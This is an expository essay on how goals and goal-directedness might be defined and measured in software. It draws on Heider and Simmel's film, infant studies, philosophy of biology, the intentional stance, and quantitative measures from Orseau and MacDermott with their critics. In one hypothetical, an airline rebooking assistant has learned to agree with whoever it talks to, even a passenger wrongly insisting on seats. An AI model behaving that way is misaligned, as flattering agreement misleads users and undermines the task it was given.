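# How to define goals and motivations in software, and whether the definitions can be tested

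## What people mean by a goal, and where a program could have one

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed towards. The system can be a person, an animal, a thermostat or a computer program. By this definition, a salmon swimming upriver has the goal of reaching the stream where it hatched, and a route planner has the goal of getting a driver to an address. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since at least the 1940s about what "directed" requires.

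The disagreement now matters in practice because researchers are running experiments to find out whether language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a text, such as those behind chatbots) have goals, and which ones. The results mean little unless the researchers decide beforehand what counts as having a goal.

### The vocabulary

Everyday speech runs together several words that researchers keep apart.

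| Term | Meaning | In an animal | In a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed | reaching the home stream, for a salmon | reaching the address, for a route planner |
| Goal-directedness | the extent to which a system's behaviour is directed at some goal, whichever goal it is | higher in a rat that finds a way round a blocked passage than in one that keeps running into the wall | higher in a planner that recalculates after a missed turn than in one that reads out a fixed list of directions |
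| Motivation | what makes a system pursue a goal at all, how strongly, and in preference to its other goals | hunger, which at some point outweighs a rat's fear of open ground | the battery level at which a robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning and heads for its charger |
| Desire | a mental state of wanting some outcome, which produces action together with beliefs | a jay's wanting to keep the food it has hidden | an entry in the list that some planning programs label "desires" |
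| Intention | a commitment to a particular plan for bringing an outcome about | a jay's plan to hide its food once the other birds have gone | the plan that such a program has adopted and keeps to while it remains feasible |
| Policy | the rule, written or learned, by which a system chooses actions in each situation | a moth's rule of flying towards light | a chess program's rule for picking a move in each position |
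| Reward | the number a learning system receives in training to score what it has done | strictly none; the nearest thing is the food pellet a rat gets for pressing a lever | plus one for a won game, minus one for a lost one |
| Utility function | an assignment of numbers to outcomes, higher for the more preferred | the value a biologist gives each feeding site to model where a bird will forage | the score a delivery program gives each set of routes for time and fuel |

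Some of these examples are contentious. "Desire" and "intention" name mental states, and people dispute whether a jay has them, let alone a planning program. "Goal" implies less, since someone can say that the goal of the salmon's journey is the home stream without supposing that the salmon wants anything.

Policies and rewards are different from goals. Every program that acts has a policy, even one that reads its moves off a list, so having a policy is no evidence of having a goal. Reinforcement learning is training that changes a system's policy so that it earns more reward. The training procedure computes the reward as a number and uses it to adjust the program, but the finished program does not necessarily pursue that number or what it was supposed to measure. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits may likewise keep sitting when there are none.

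### Four places for a goal

A goal could be in several places in or around a piece of software. An imaginary example is a rebooking assistant that an airline builds as a language model agent, meaning that a language model runs in a loop in which it observes, chooses actions and sees their results. The airline built it to reduce phone calls to its staff. That is the designer's purpose, and it exists in the heads and memos of people at the airline, whether or not the program contains any trace of it. The code around the model has a variable called "goal" that holds the words "passenger rebooked", and the loop stops when another piece of code reports that this has happened. The model was trained on people's scores of its answers and, in this example, learned a tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Nobody wrote down this learned disposition, which is spread over the millions or billions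 of numbers that make up the network. A passenger then types the instruction "find the cheapest seat before Friday" into the prompt, which is the text the model works from.

These goals can conflict. If the passenger insists that a sold-out flight has seats, the disposition to agree works against the variable, while any answer that keeps the passenger off the phone, right or wrong, might serve the airline's purpose. So the question "what is the assistant's goal?" has no single answer until someone specifies where to look, and the evidence differs from place to place. A researcher can ask the designers about their purpose. To study the variable, the researcher can read the code and see what happens when the value changes, and to study the instruction, they can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour follows. The learned disposition is harder to find, because the researcher has to watch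 the system in situations unlike its training or look inside the network.

Reading a program's code to find its goals is harder than it sounds, because the names in the code can mislead. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave their programs and data structures names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and then mistook the name for the achievement. A researcher who does this is "until proven innocent" begging the question, and he misleads himself most. McDermott's remedy, quoted in the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the main loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it did part of the job the old name described.

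Renaming the airline's variable to "x17" throughout the code also leaves the assistant's behavior unchanged. Whether the assistant really has the goal of rebooking passengers must therefore depend on what the program does with the variable, specifically whether it checks the state of the booking against the variable and whether a different value would produce different actions.

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found that the habit persisted 45 years later. She quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who said of its Go-playing program that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players not just mimic them". This is unobjectionable as a description of DeepMind's own aim. If it describes AlphaGo, it could mean that the training procedure scored the program on whether it won, or that the finished program picks its moves in order to win,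 and these two claims need separate evidence.

### How readily people see goals

McDermott's researcher had built the thing he was describing, but ordinary observers attribute goals with much less to go on. Phillips and colleagues (2002) distinguish a narrow layer of everyday understanding of other people, in which people take an action to have a purpose, from a larger one, in which they also credit the actor with beliefs and desires. The classic demonstration used cardboard to elicit both.

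For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They cut the shapes out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

The first group, 34 women, only had to write down what happened in the film. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men and a girl.

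The 36 women in the second group were told to treat the shapes as persons, so it proves nothing that they did. The questions were also leading ("Why did the two triangles fight?"). The women's answers were strikingly similar. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Thirty-four said the large triangle broke the house because it was furious that the other two had escaped.

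A third group of 44 viewers watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. They included a prisoner escaping his executioner, parents quarrelling over a child, and Man, Woman and Evil in the grip of Fate. The shapes and their paths were the same as before, but viewers saw different goals in them when the order was reversed.

Heider and Simmel themselves needed the language of goals to describe the film. Their list of scenes has the large triangle "chasing" the disc, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Goals summarized the film very efficiently, but the cardboard shapes had none. The purpose behind the movements belonged to the people moving the shapes, and the viewers mistakenly attributed it to the shapes.

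Infants may do something similar before they can talk, though the evidence is shakier than its fame suggests. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until their interest dropped. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy. Babies tend to look longer at what they did not expect, and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy. They seemed to have expected it to reach for the same toy, not the same place. The effect was weaker at five months, and nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead of a hand.

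Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that the babies might have linked the hand with the toy without understanding that the hand moved *in order to* get it. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, had already set a stricter requirement. To show that a baby ascribes a goal, an experiment must show that the baby expects the most sensible action towards that goal in a new situation. Their 12-month-olds watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball, and then the experimenters removed the obstacle. The babies looked longer when the ball still jumped, which now served no purpose, than when it went straight. Babies who had merely got used to jumping should have looked longer at the straight approach. The effect did not appear when the obstacle had stood behind the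 ball from the start, so that the jump had never been necessary.

Csibra reports the same result for nine-month-olds. He also describes 12-month-olds who watched a big ball chase a small one. They never saw it catch the small ball, but they still formed expectations that fit the goal of catching it. On his account, babies relate the movement, the surroundings and the end state, and check whether the movement is an efficient way to reach that end. They need no notion of a mind to do this, so they would be using the narrow layer of the everyday idea of a goal without the larger one.

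Later attempts to repeat such findings have been less successful. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, used data from a video version of one of Woodward's experiments with 30 nine-month-olds. Looking times were tied to the hand's familiar path, whichever toy it grabbed. Seven teams then analysed the babies' pupil sizes. Two found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about what they had found. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, worked across several laboratories and found that infants' eyes anticipate paths, not goals. However, Sirois and colleagues also review many successful variations on Woodward's design, so it is still unclear whether infants understand actions in terms of goals.

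The adult result matters more for software. If 33 of 34 students see cardboard cut-outs as living beings, we should expect people to have a strong impression that a chatbot wants something whether or not it does, so that impression is weak evidence that it does.

Even trained biologists can mistake simple rule-following for planning. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts the case of the Portia spider, which hunts by making long detours around obstacles. The spider appears to plan its route, because it seems to scan the terrain first and loses sight of its prey on the way. Experiments showed that it picks its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

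### Three kinds of goal talk in biology

Okasha, a philosopher of biology, asks whether statements of the form "the goal of x is y" are ever literally true of living things. He finds that biologists make such statements in three contexts, which are easy to confuse.

In the mid-twentieth century, the argument about goals was about processes that reach an endpoint despite disturbances. For example, the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, a tadpole turns into a frog, and a salmon returns home. The philosopher Ernest Nagel said such processes are marked by persistence, which is returning to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is reaching the goal from different starting points.

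Researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in a stricter sense, to mean action that comes from an inner representation of the outcome, something like a desire combined with a belief. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, and adjust the act to the predator's position and movements. The researcher who studied them concluded that plovers want to lead the predator away from their young.

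Evolutionary biologists talk about whole organisms as if they were agents whose traits are means to survive and reproduce. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say they do this "because they want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead.

Two scientists could agree on every fact about an insect flying towards a light and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because they define the word differently. Nagel and his contemporaries would have called the flight goal-directed, while in the study of animal behaviour it is a standard example of mere instinct.

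Okasha's answer depends on the context. He is sceptical about attributing goals to self-correcting processes. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help explain how a salmon navigates, and perhaps the members of this large class share only the fact that they strike people as purposeful, much as the triangles did. He would accept goal-directedness as an objective property only if the processes shared an inner mechanism, and the best candidate he can find is a representation of the end state that helps to cause the process. He thinks that attributing goals to animals is probably correct in some cases, because human behaviour comes from such representations and other animals share our ancestry and much of our neurophysiology.

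He regards the evolutionary talk as metaphor, since a honeybee's nervous system is too simple for the bee to want any such thing. But he thinks the metaphor is useful only if the organism's traits serve one overall end. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This benefits the parasite, so a biologist who asks what the ant is trying to achieve will not understand the behavior.

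### What an operational definition has to do

Whether something literally has a goal is a question for philosophical analysis, which tries to state what having a goal consists of. An operational definition only specifies a procedure for deciding whether the term applies. The two can give different answers. For example, a doctor may understand a fever to be a rise in the temperature that the body regulates itself to, but diagnose one from a thermometer reading above 38 degrees. A runner overheating on a hot day can have a reading above 38 degrees without having a fever.

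Okasha argues that Nagel confuses the question of what makes a process goal-directed with the question of how people tell that it is. The biologist Ernst Mayr had defined goal-directed processes as those that an inner program guides, and Nagel objected that nobody observes the program when judging whether a process has a goal. Okasha replies that this may be so, but how people tell is at best a fallible guide to what makes a process goal-directed. He adds that if there is a difference between really wanting something and behaving in every respect as if one did, no behavioural experiment can detect it. Even for animals, he does not expect fully explicit criteria and thinks some judgement will always be necessary. An operational definition of a goal can therefore be useful without fully capturing what a goal is.

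A test of whether a system has a goal is useful only if some possible result would oblige the tester to conclude that it does not. No result can do this if the tester may choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. The tester could then say that a chess program that lost had the goal of losing, or that a rock has the goal of staying where it is.

A test for goals must also agree with the clear cases. Okasha's survey includes some difficult ones. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, but Nagel, for one, thought it should not count as having a goal. A salmon whose home stream has dried up has a goal it will never reach. A test that looks only for reliably reached endpoints gets both cases wrong. A test that looks for a variable named GOAL is even worse, because its result changes when a programmer renames the variable.

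But someone has to decide which cases are clear. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both treated their own verdicts as the data, and Heider and Simmel's film gives us good reason to distrust such verdicts. The safest cases are those on which people still agree once they know how the thing works. People who have seen the cardboard and glass plate used to make the film, for example, don't think the triangle was angry.

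Most of the effort, though, goes into separating the goal from rival explanations of the same behaviour. The infant experiments are useful to people who study software because they show how to do this, whatever they show about infants. Reaching for the bear and reaching to the left are the same movement until somebody moves the bear. Woodward's swap and the removal of the obstacle both change the situation so that the two explanations predict different things. The same method can be used on the airline's assistant. If it always offers the cheapest seat, it may be selecting for price, or it may be offering the first seat on a list that happens to run from cheap to expensive. When the list is reversed, an assistant that selects for price will still offer the cheapest seat, while one that takes the first seat will offer the most expensive.

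The main definitions differ over what a test for goals should examine. Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance", hold that a system has goals and beliefs if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, so they examine how well that supposition predicts what the system does. Control-based definitions require a state that the system restores after a disturbance, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Others require an internal representation of the outcome that the system actually uses to select its actions. Historical definitions depend on which effects of a behaviour led selection or training to preserve it. Some philosophers and psychologists would reserve the word "wanting" for systems that have needs or feelings, which would exclude a thermostat.

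## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

An interpretationist decides whether a chess program has the goal of winning by asking how well that goal explains its moves, without needing to inspect the program's internals. There is a serious argument for this approach, although it can seem suspiciously easy, and researchers have since turned it into a numerical measure that they can calculate.

### Predicting by assuming rationality

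Dennett presented the view as a method of prediction. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People do this routinely. If a friend who drinks coffee every morning is standing outside a café at nine, we can predict, without knowing any physiology, that the friend will go in and buy coffee.

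Dennett calls predicting behaviour from goals the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical and design stances. Astronomers take the physical stance when they predict an eclipse from the laws of motion. Someone who sets an alarm clock without knowing what is inside takes the design stance, and expects the clock to do what its makers built it to do. The more abstract stances save work, but they can fail where the physical stance would not. For example, the design stance wrongly predicts that an alarm clock ruined by water will still ring. The intentional stance is worth the risk of error when the other two take too much work. A good chess player, for instance, can often guess a strong program's reply by looking for the best move.

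*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing beliefs and goals to a program is useful even when its complete text is available. The text and the program's surroundings determine everything it will do, but an observer usually cannot see what state a running program is in, and simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Someone who knows a program's goals can also make general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would establish.

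McCarthy also thought that such talk helps people repair things. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, so both hypotheses were false, but they were sensible, and he could check each one without knowing how either thermostat worked inside.

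McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. His better argument is that a description in terms of a goal fits all thermostats, including models that nobody has built yet, while a description of the mechanism fits only some, since one thermostat may sense the temperature with a bending metal strip and another with an electronic sensor. This is the strongest reason to think that goals pick out a real pattern, as Dennett puts it, and are more than a convenience for people who can't work out the physics.

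McCarthy made a similar point with a thought experiment. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and some patterns of cells can work as computers. McCarthy imagined robots made of such patterns, with complete knowledge of their world's rules and starting state. They still could not predict one another by simulation, because a simulation that runs inside the world is slower than the world itself. He claimed, without proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with others would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to them.

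McCarthy set a standard for ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine. The machine should mostly do what it "believes" will achieve its goals, and an ascription is better the more behaviour it accounts for and the fewer beliefs it needs. By this standard, we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone that just lies there. McCarthy thought two quite different sets of beliefs and goals would rarely meet the standard equally well. He compared the problem to breaking a code, where nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. This now looks optimistic for goals, since many utility functions can fit the same behaviour.

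### Apples, chatbots and new names

Interpretationism needs criteria for explaining behaviour "well". Without them, the rock from the last section would count as having the goal of staying where it is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three. An explanation's predictions should be accurate (accuracy), cover a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently (power), and be easy to derive (tractability).

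If we know that a person wants coffee, we can predict that they will stop after a few cups and will probably want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody can use it to predict whether a friend will want coffee. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is also easy, but it doesn't help us predict the fall, because nothing else indicates when the apple wants to fall.

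The criterion of power also rules out Heider and Simmel's triangle, because attributing goals to it doesn't help us predict anything beyond the film. If someone moved the disc to another corner without changing the triangle's path, the triangle would keep "chasing" an empty patch of screen.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs to language models. A complete explanation of a model's output would consist roughly of the training text, the task of predicting the next word, and the numbers that the network learned. That explanation is accurate but too unwieldy to use. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. This answer is much easier to predict if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor. A model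 can make some errors and still count as having beliefs, just as people do despite slips of the tongue. But if a model contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would have to conclude that it believed nothing.

Their more original argument is about names. The rival view, which they call bibliotechnism, is that a language model is like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words have meaning the way a photocopy's do. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because a chain of causes links the copy to someone who meant him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even sentences nobody has written before could inherit their meaning this way.

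But then they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and relate some facts. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote pamphlets against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, no text in its training data used that name for him, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

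On a standard theory of names, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald ask which human could have supplied that intention when a model introduces a name. The people who scored the model's answers in training might have, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could introduce names too. The builders could have made the same model for a different purpose, and a random process could have produced the same prompt with no one typing it. A reader's understanding isn't enough either. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. If no human supplied the intention, the model is the obvious candidate.

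How much this argument proves depends on what one already accepts. A critic can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, an option with which Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy, or look for a theory of names that doesn't require intentions. Interpretationists have less reason to do either, because on their view a language model can have intentions without being conscious or having any particular inner structure. For them, the new names are some further evidence that language models have attitudes. But the names are weak evidence about goals, because intending to call a certain man by a certain name is much less than wanting something that lasts beyond the conversation.

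### Agents and devices

The account so far relies on judgement to decide whether a goal explains a system's behaviour well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces that judgement with a calculation, which compares two ways of describing a system that takes inputs and gives outputs. A "device" description directly states which output follows which input. An "agent" description states what the system is trying to achieve, and the outputs have to be worked out from that.

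Whether the device or the agent description is simpler depends on the system. For a falling stone, the device description is much simpler, since someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls in a parabola. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A network from AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go, because its device description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

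To turn this into a probability, Orseau and colleagues take a whole collection of possible devices and a whole collection of possible agents. Each member gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen, and a weighted average over each collection gives one figure for devices and one for agents. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = agent figure / (agent figure + device figure).

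Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead. Even so, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible devices that always react the same way to the same inputs. There are only four possible agents, one for each balloon, and each usually makes a best move towards its balloon but sometimes errs. The device description was better for some paths and the agent description for others. An agent could also switch balloons and still count as an agent, provided that it did so rarely.

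Suppose, for example, that the triangle makes ten moves straight along an open corridor, with the red balloon at the far end and the other three behind it. The agent figure is about 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for ten correct moves in a row by an agent whose error rate is unknown. The device figure is 1/286, because a device facing an empty square could have done any of four things. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent.

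Suppose instead that the observer had started with a list of 100 equally likely goals, of which only the red balloon fits. The agent figure drops to 1/1,100 and the probability to about 21 per cent. The triangle has behaved exactly as before, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the observer's list.

The intentional stance predicts well when the predictor already has a good idea of what the system is likely to want. People have such an idea about other people and, to some extent, dogs, but not about a network with a trillion learned numbers. This is a general problem for the method, because we were supposed to use it to find out, among other things, whether our expectations about human goals carry over to such a network.

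The interpretationist can answer that evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting point. With 100 goals on the list, the agent description overtakes the device description again once the triangle has made 23 moves down the corridor. That answer is fair only if the right goal is on the list, since more moves won't help if it is missing.

Another difficulty arises if the collection of devices includes every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that contains a planner and a goal is then also a device, and its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for the time they take to compute their outputs. This restores much of the contrast between agents and devices but adds one more choice for the observer.

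### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better someone can predict a system by assuming it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random. They use random guessing as the comparison instead of a rival device, and call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese on the left or the right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves left or right.

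The calculation starts from a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Here the variables are the cheese's position, the direction the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The researcher then picks a variable that might be a decision, in this case the mouse's move, and a candidate utility function, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

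The next step is to work out how a system with this utility function would behave. A clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, from −1 to +1, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) In these policies, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the utility expected from it), where β is how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse chooses each action with equal probability, at large positive values it almost always goes to the cheese, and at negative values it does worse than chance.

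Finally, the researcher finds the policy in this family that best predicts what the mouse does, and compares it with random guessing. Each policy's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made. Perfect prediction scores 0, and worse predictions score further below 0.

Take a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-predicting policy also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which means an average utility of 0.6 and β = ln 2. Its predictions get

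0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness with respect to the cheese is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction is perfect, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

The score measures evidence. A mouse that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.19 out of 0.69 because its record is not very far from what tossing a coin might produce. If a mouse gets the cheese in 16 of 20 runs, the 0.8 policy makes that record about 47 times as probable as coin-tossing does. If it succeeds in all 20, the perfect policy makes the record about a million times as probable as coin-tossing does.

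The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Goal-directedness with respect to the cheese |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. The levels of competence run down to −1, so one of the candidate policies is to avoid the cheese every time, and that policy predicts this mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a performance was an accident. A mouse has to keep track of where the cheese is to avoid it every time, just as it would to find it. They mention that one could give a minus sign to any mouse that does worse than chance. A researcher who reports a high score should also report the sign of β, since the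 score alone does not show whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

Researchers often don't know which utility function to try, so the method searches a class of them and keeps the highest score. When utility depends only on the cheese, this is easy. Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, so the only cases to check are wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step, which guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

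They tested this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent has to get from one corner to another without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They made the best policy depart from its best move increasingly often, from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. The scores fell towards zero, whether they used the world's actual reward or let the method search for a utility function. This is reassuring, but the world is tiny, and they warn that the calculation may be infeasible for large ones.

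The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher includes. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own action. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the researcher leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

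### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can objectively measure goal-directedness. They begin with variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that, unless it is qualified, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

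MacDermott and colleagues had proved the opposite, that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If a maze has no cheese, every policy achieves the same average utility. The most random policy that achieves it picks every action uniformly at random, so it predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true only because every behaviour scores zero.

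The case shows that the definition is sometimes too strict, which is the reverse of the problem they describe. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze scores zero for cheese, and the salmon whose home stream has dried up also scores zero, although both seem to have a goal. A researcher can get round this by also testing the mouse in mazes that contain cheese, if such tests are possible.

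In the next variation, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it has only one option, and its highest possible score is ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero result may apply to this case.

They are less sure about a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. They say that the answer depends on how one formalizes the situation. If the only outcome in the model is whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy again achieves the same utility and the score is zero. If the model also records the side from which the mouse fell in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left. They are right that the formalization matters, but each version has a definite answer, and the two answers are about different goals.

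The last case is a problem of computation. Two mice smell the same cheese, and each sees what the other does while making its own decision. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Because each decision depends on the other, the arrows in the causal diagram form a cycle, which the method does not allow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the game-theoretic methods for resolving such cycles need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

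The zero result does not apply here, because each mouse can affect who gets the cheese. However, the circular dependence between the mice disappears if each reacts to the other's previous move. A researcher who keeps the second mouse's habits fixed can treat that mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, but the score then holds only for those habits. This is a serious limitation for software that deals with people, because people change their habits in response to the software.

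### How finely to describe the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's best objection is about what they call granularity. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or just stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can tell whether the system is directed at the goal with the condition or without it.

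The proof about outcomes that a system cannot affect does not resolve this objection, because the mouse affects all of these outcomes. If there is only ever one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any piece" get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision influences a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. So if the mouse's move affects its hunger only through the cheese, relieving hunger can never score higher than getting cheese, even if relieving hunger is the mouse's ultimate goal.

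The researchers' own experiments include an example. In the world with the cliff, they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each size. The score for the actual reward fell as the area grew, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when the method searched for a utility function instead of using the actual reward. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares fits its behaviour more closely than the actual reward does. The method therefore assigned the policy a narrower goal than the one it was best for.

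An interpretationist could reply that people's goals are no more precise. Someone who goes out for coffee may have no settled view on whether tea would do until the café runs out of coffee. Where there is a fact about which goal a system has, researchers can find it by changing the situation, for example by putting a second piece of cheese in the maze or blocking the nearest square. The possible conditions are endless, but researchers only need to test the ones that matter to them. That is enough for an operational definition, though researchers must then give up on discovering *the* goal of a system from one set of observations.

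### The lookup table

Another objection is that a system could behave exactly as if it had a goal without having one. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to an hour long. It answers each remark by looking up the conversation so far and printing the next line. The machine would talk like a person, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence. The same argument applies to goals. By the interpretationist's test, the machine wants what a person who talked like that would want, even though it only looks up lines and prints them.

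The score depends only on what the mouse does, so a mouse that follows a two-line table ("cheese left, go left; cheese right, go right") scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that works out where to go. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence, and think there is a strong case for describing their AlphaGo network in terms of goals even though it only reacts to the position on the board.

Lederman and Mahowald give a partial answer in their discussion of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. They say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, it would still have no beliefs or desires, because we can predict its mistakes by assuming it is a lookup table, but not by assuming it has a mind. This is a good answer about ELIZA, but Block's machine doesn't make those mistakes.

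The interpretationist can also point out that nobody could build the machine. Even with only ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Anything that talks like a person therefore has to produce its answers from something far more compact than a table. In practice, then, flexible behaviour over a huge range of situations is good evidence that a system isn't just looking things up. This defends interpretationism as a test, but it doesn't answer Block's objection to the claim that there is nothing more to having a mind than behaving in the right way. Interpretationists who keep that claim have to accept that the table would have goals.

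### Whether relative means arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize the worry about how to set up the model. They list four things a system must have to be an agent: a boundary between it and its surroundings, actions that originate in it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what happens. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

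A person's walking stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Whether an action originates in a system depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Even a broken thermostat that always puts out 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of that principle as arbitrary.

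Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a system fits the model the observer used, not an underlying property of the system. They would keep such scores but want researchers to be open about the assumptions behind them.

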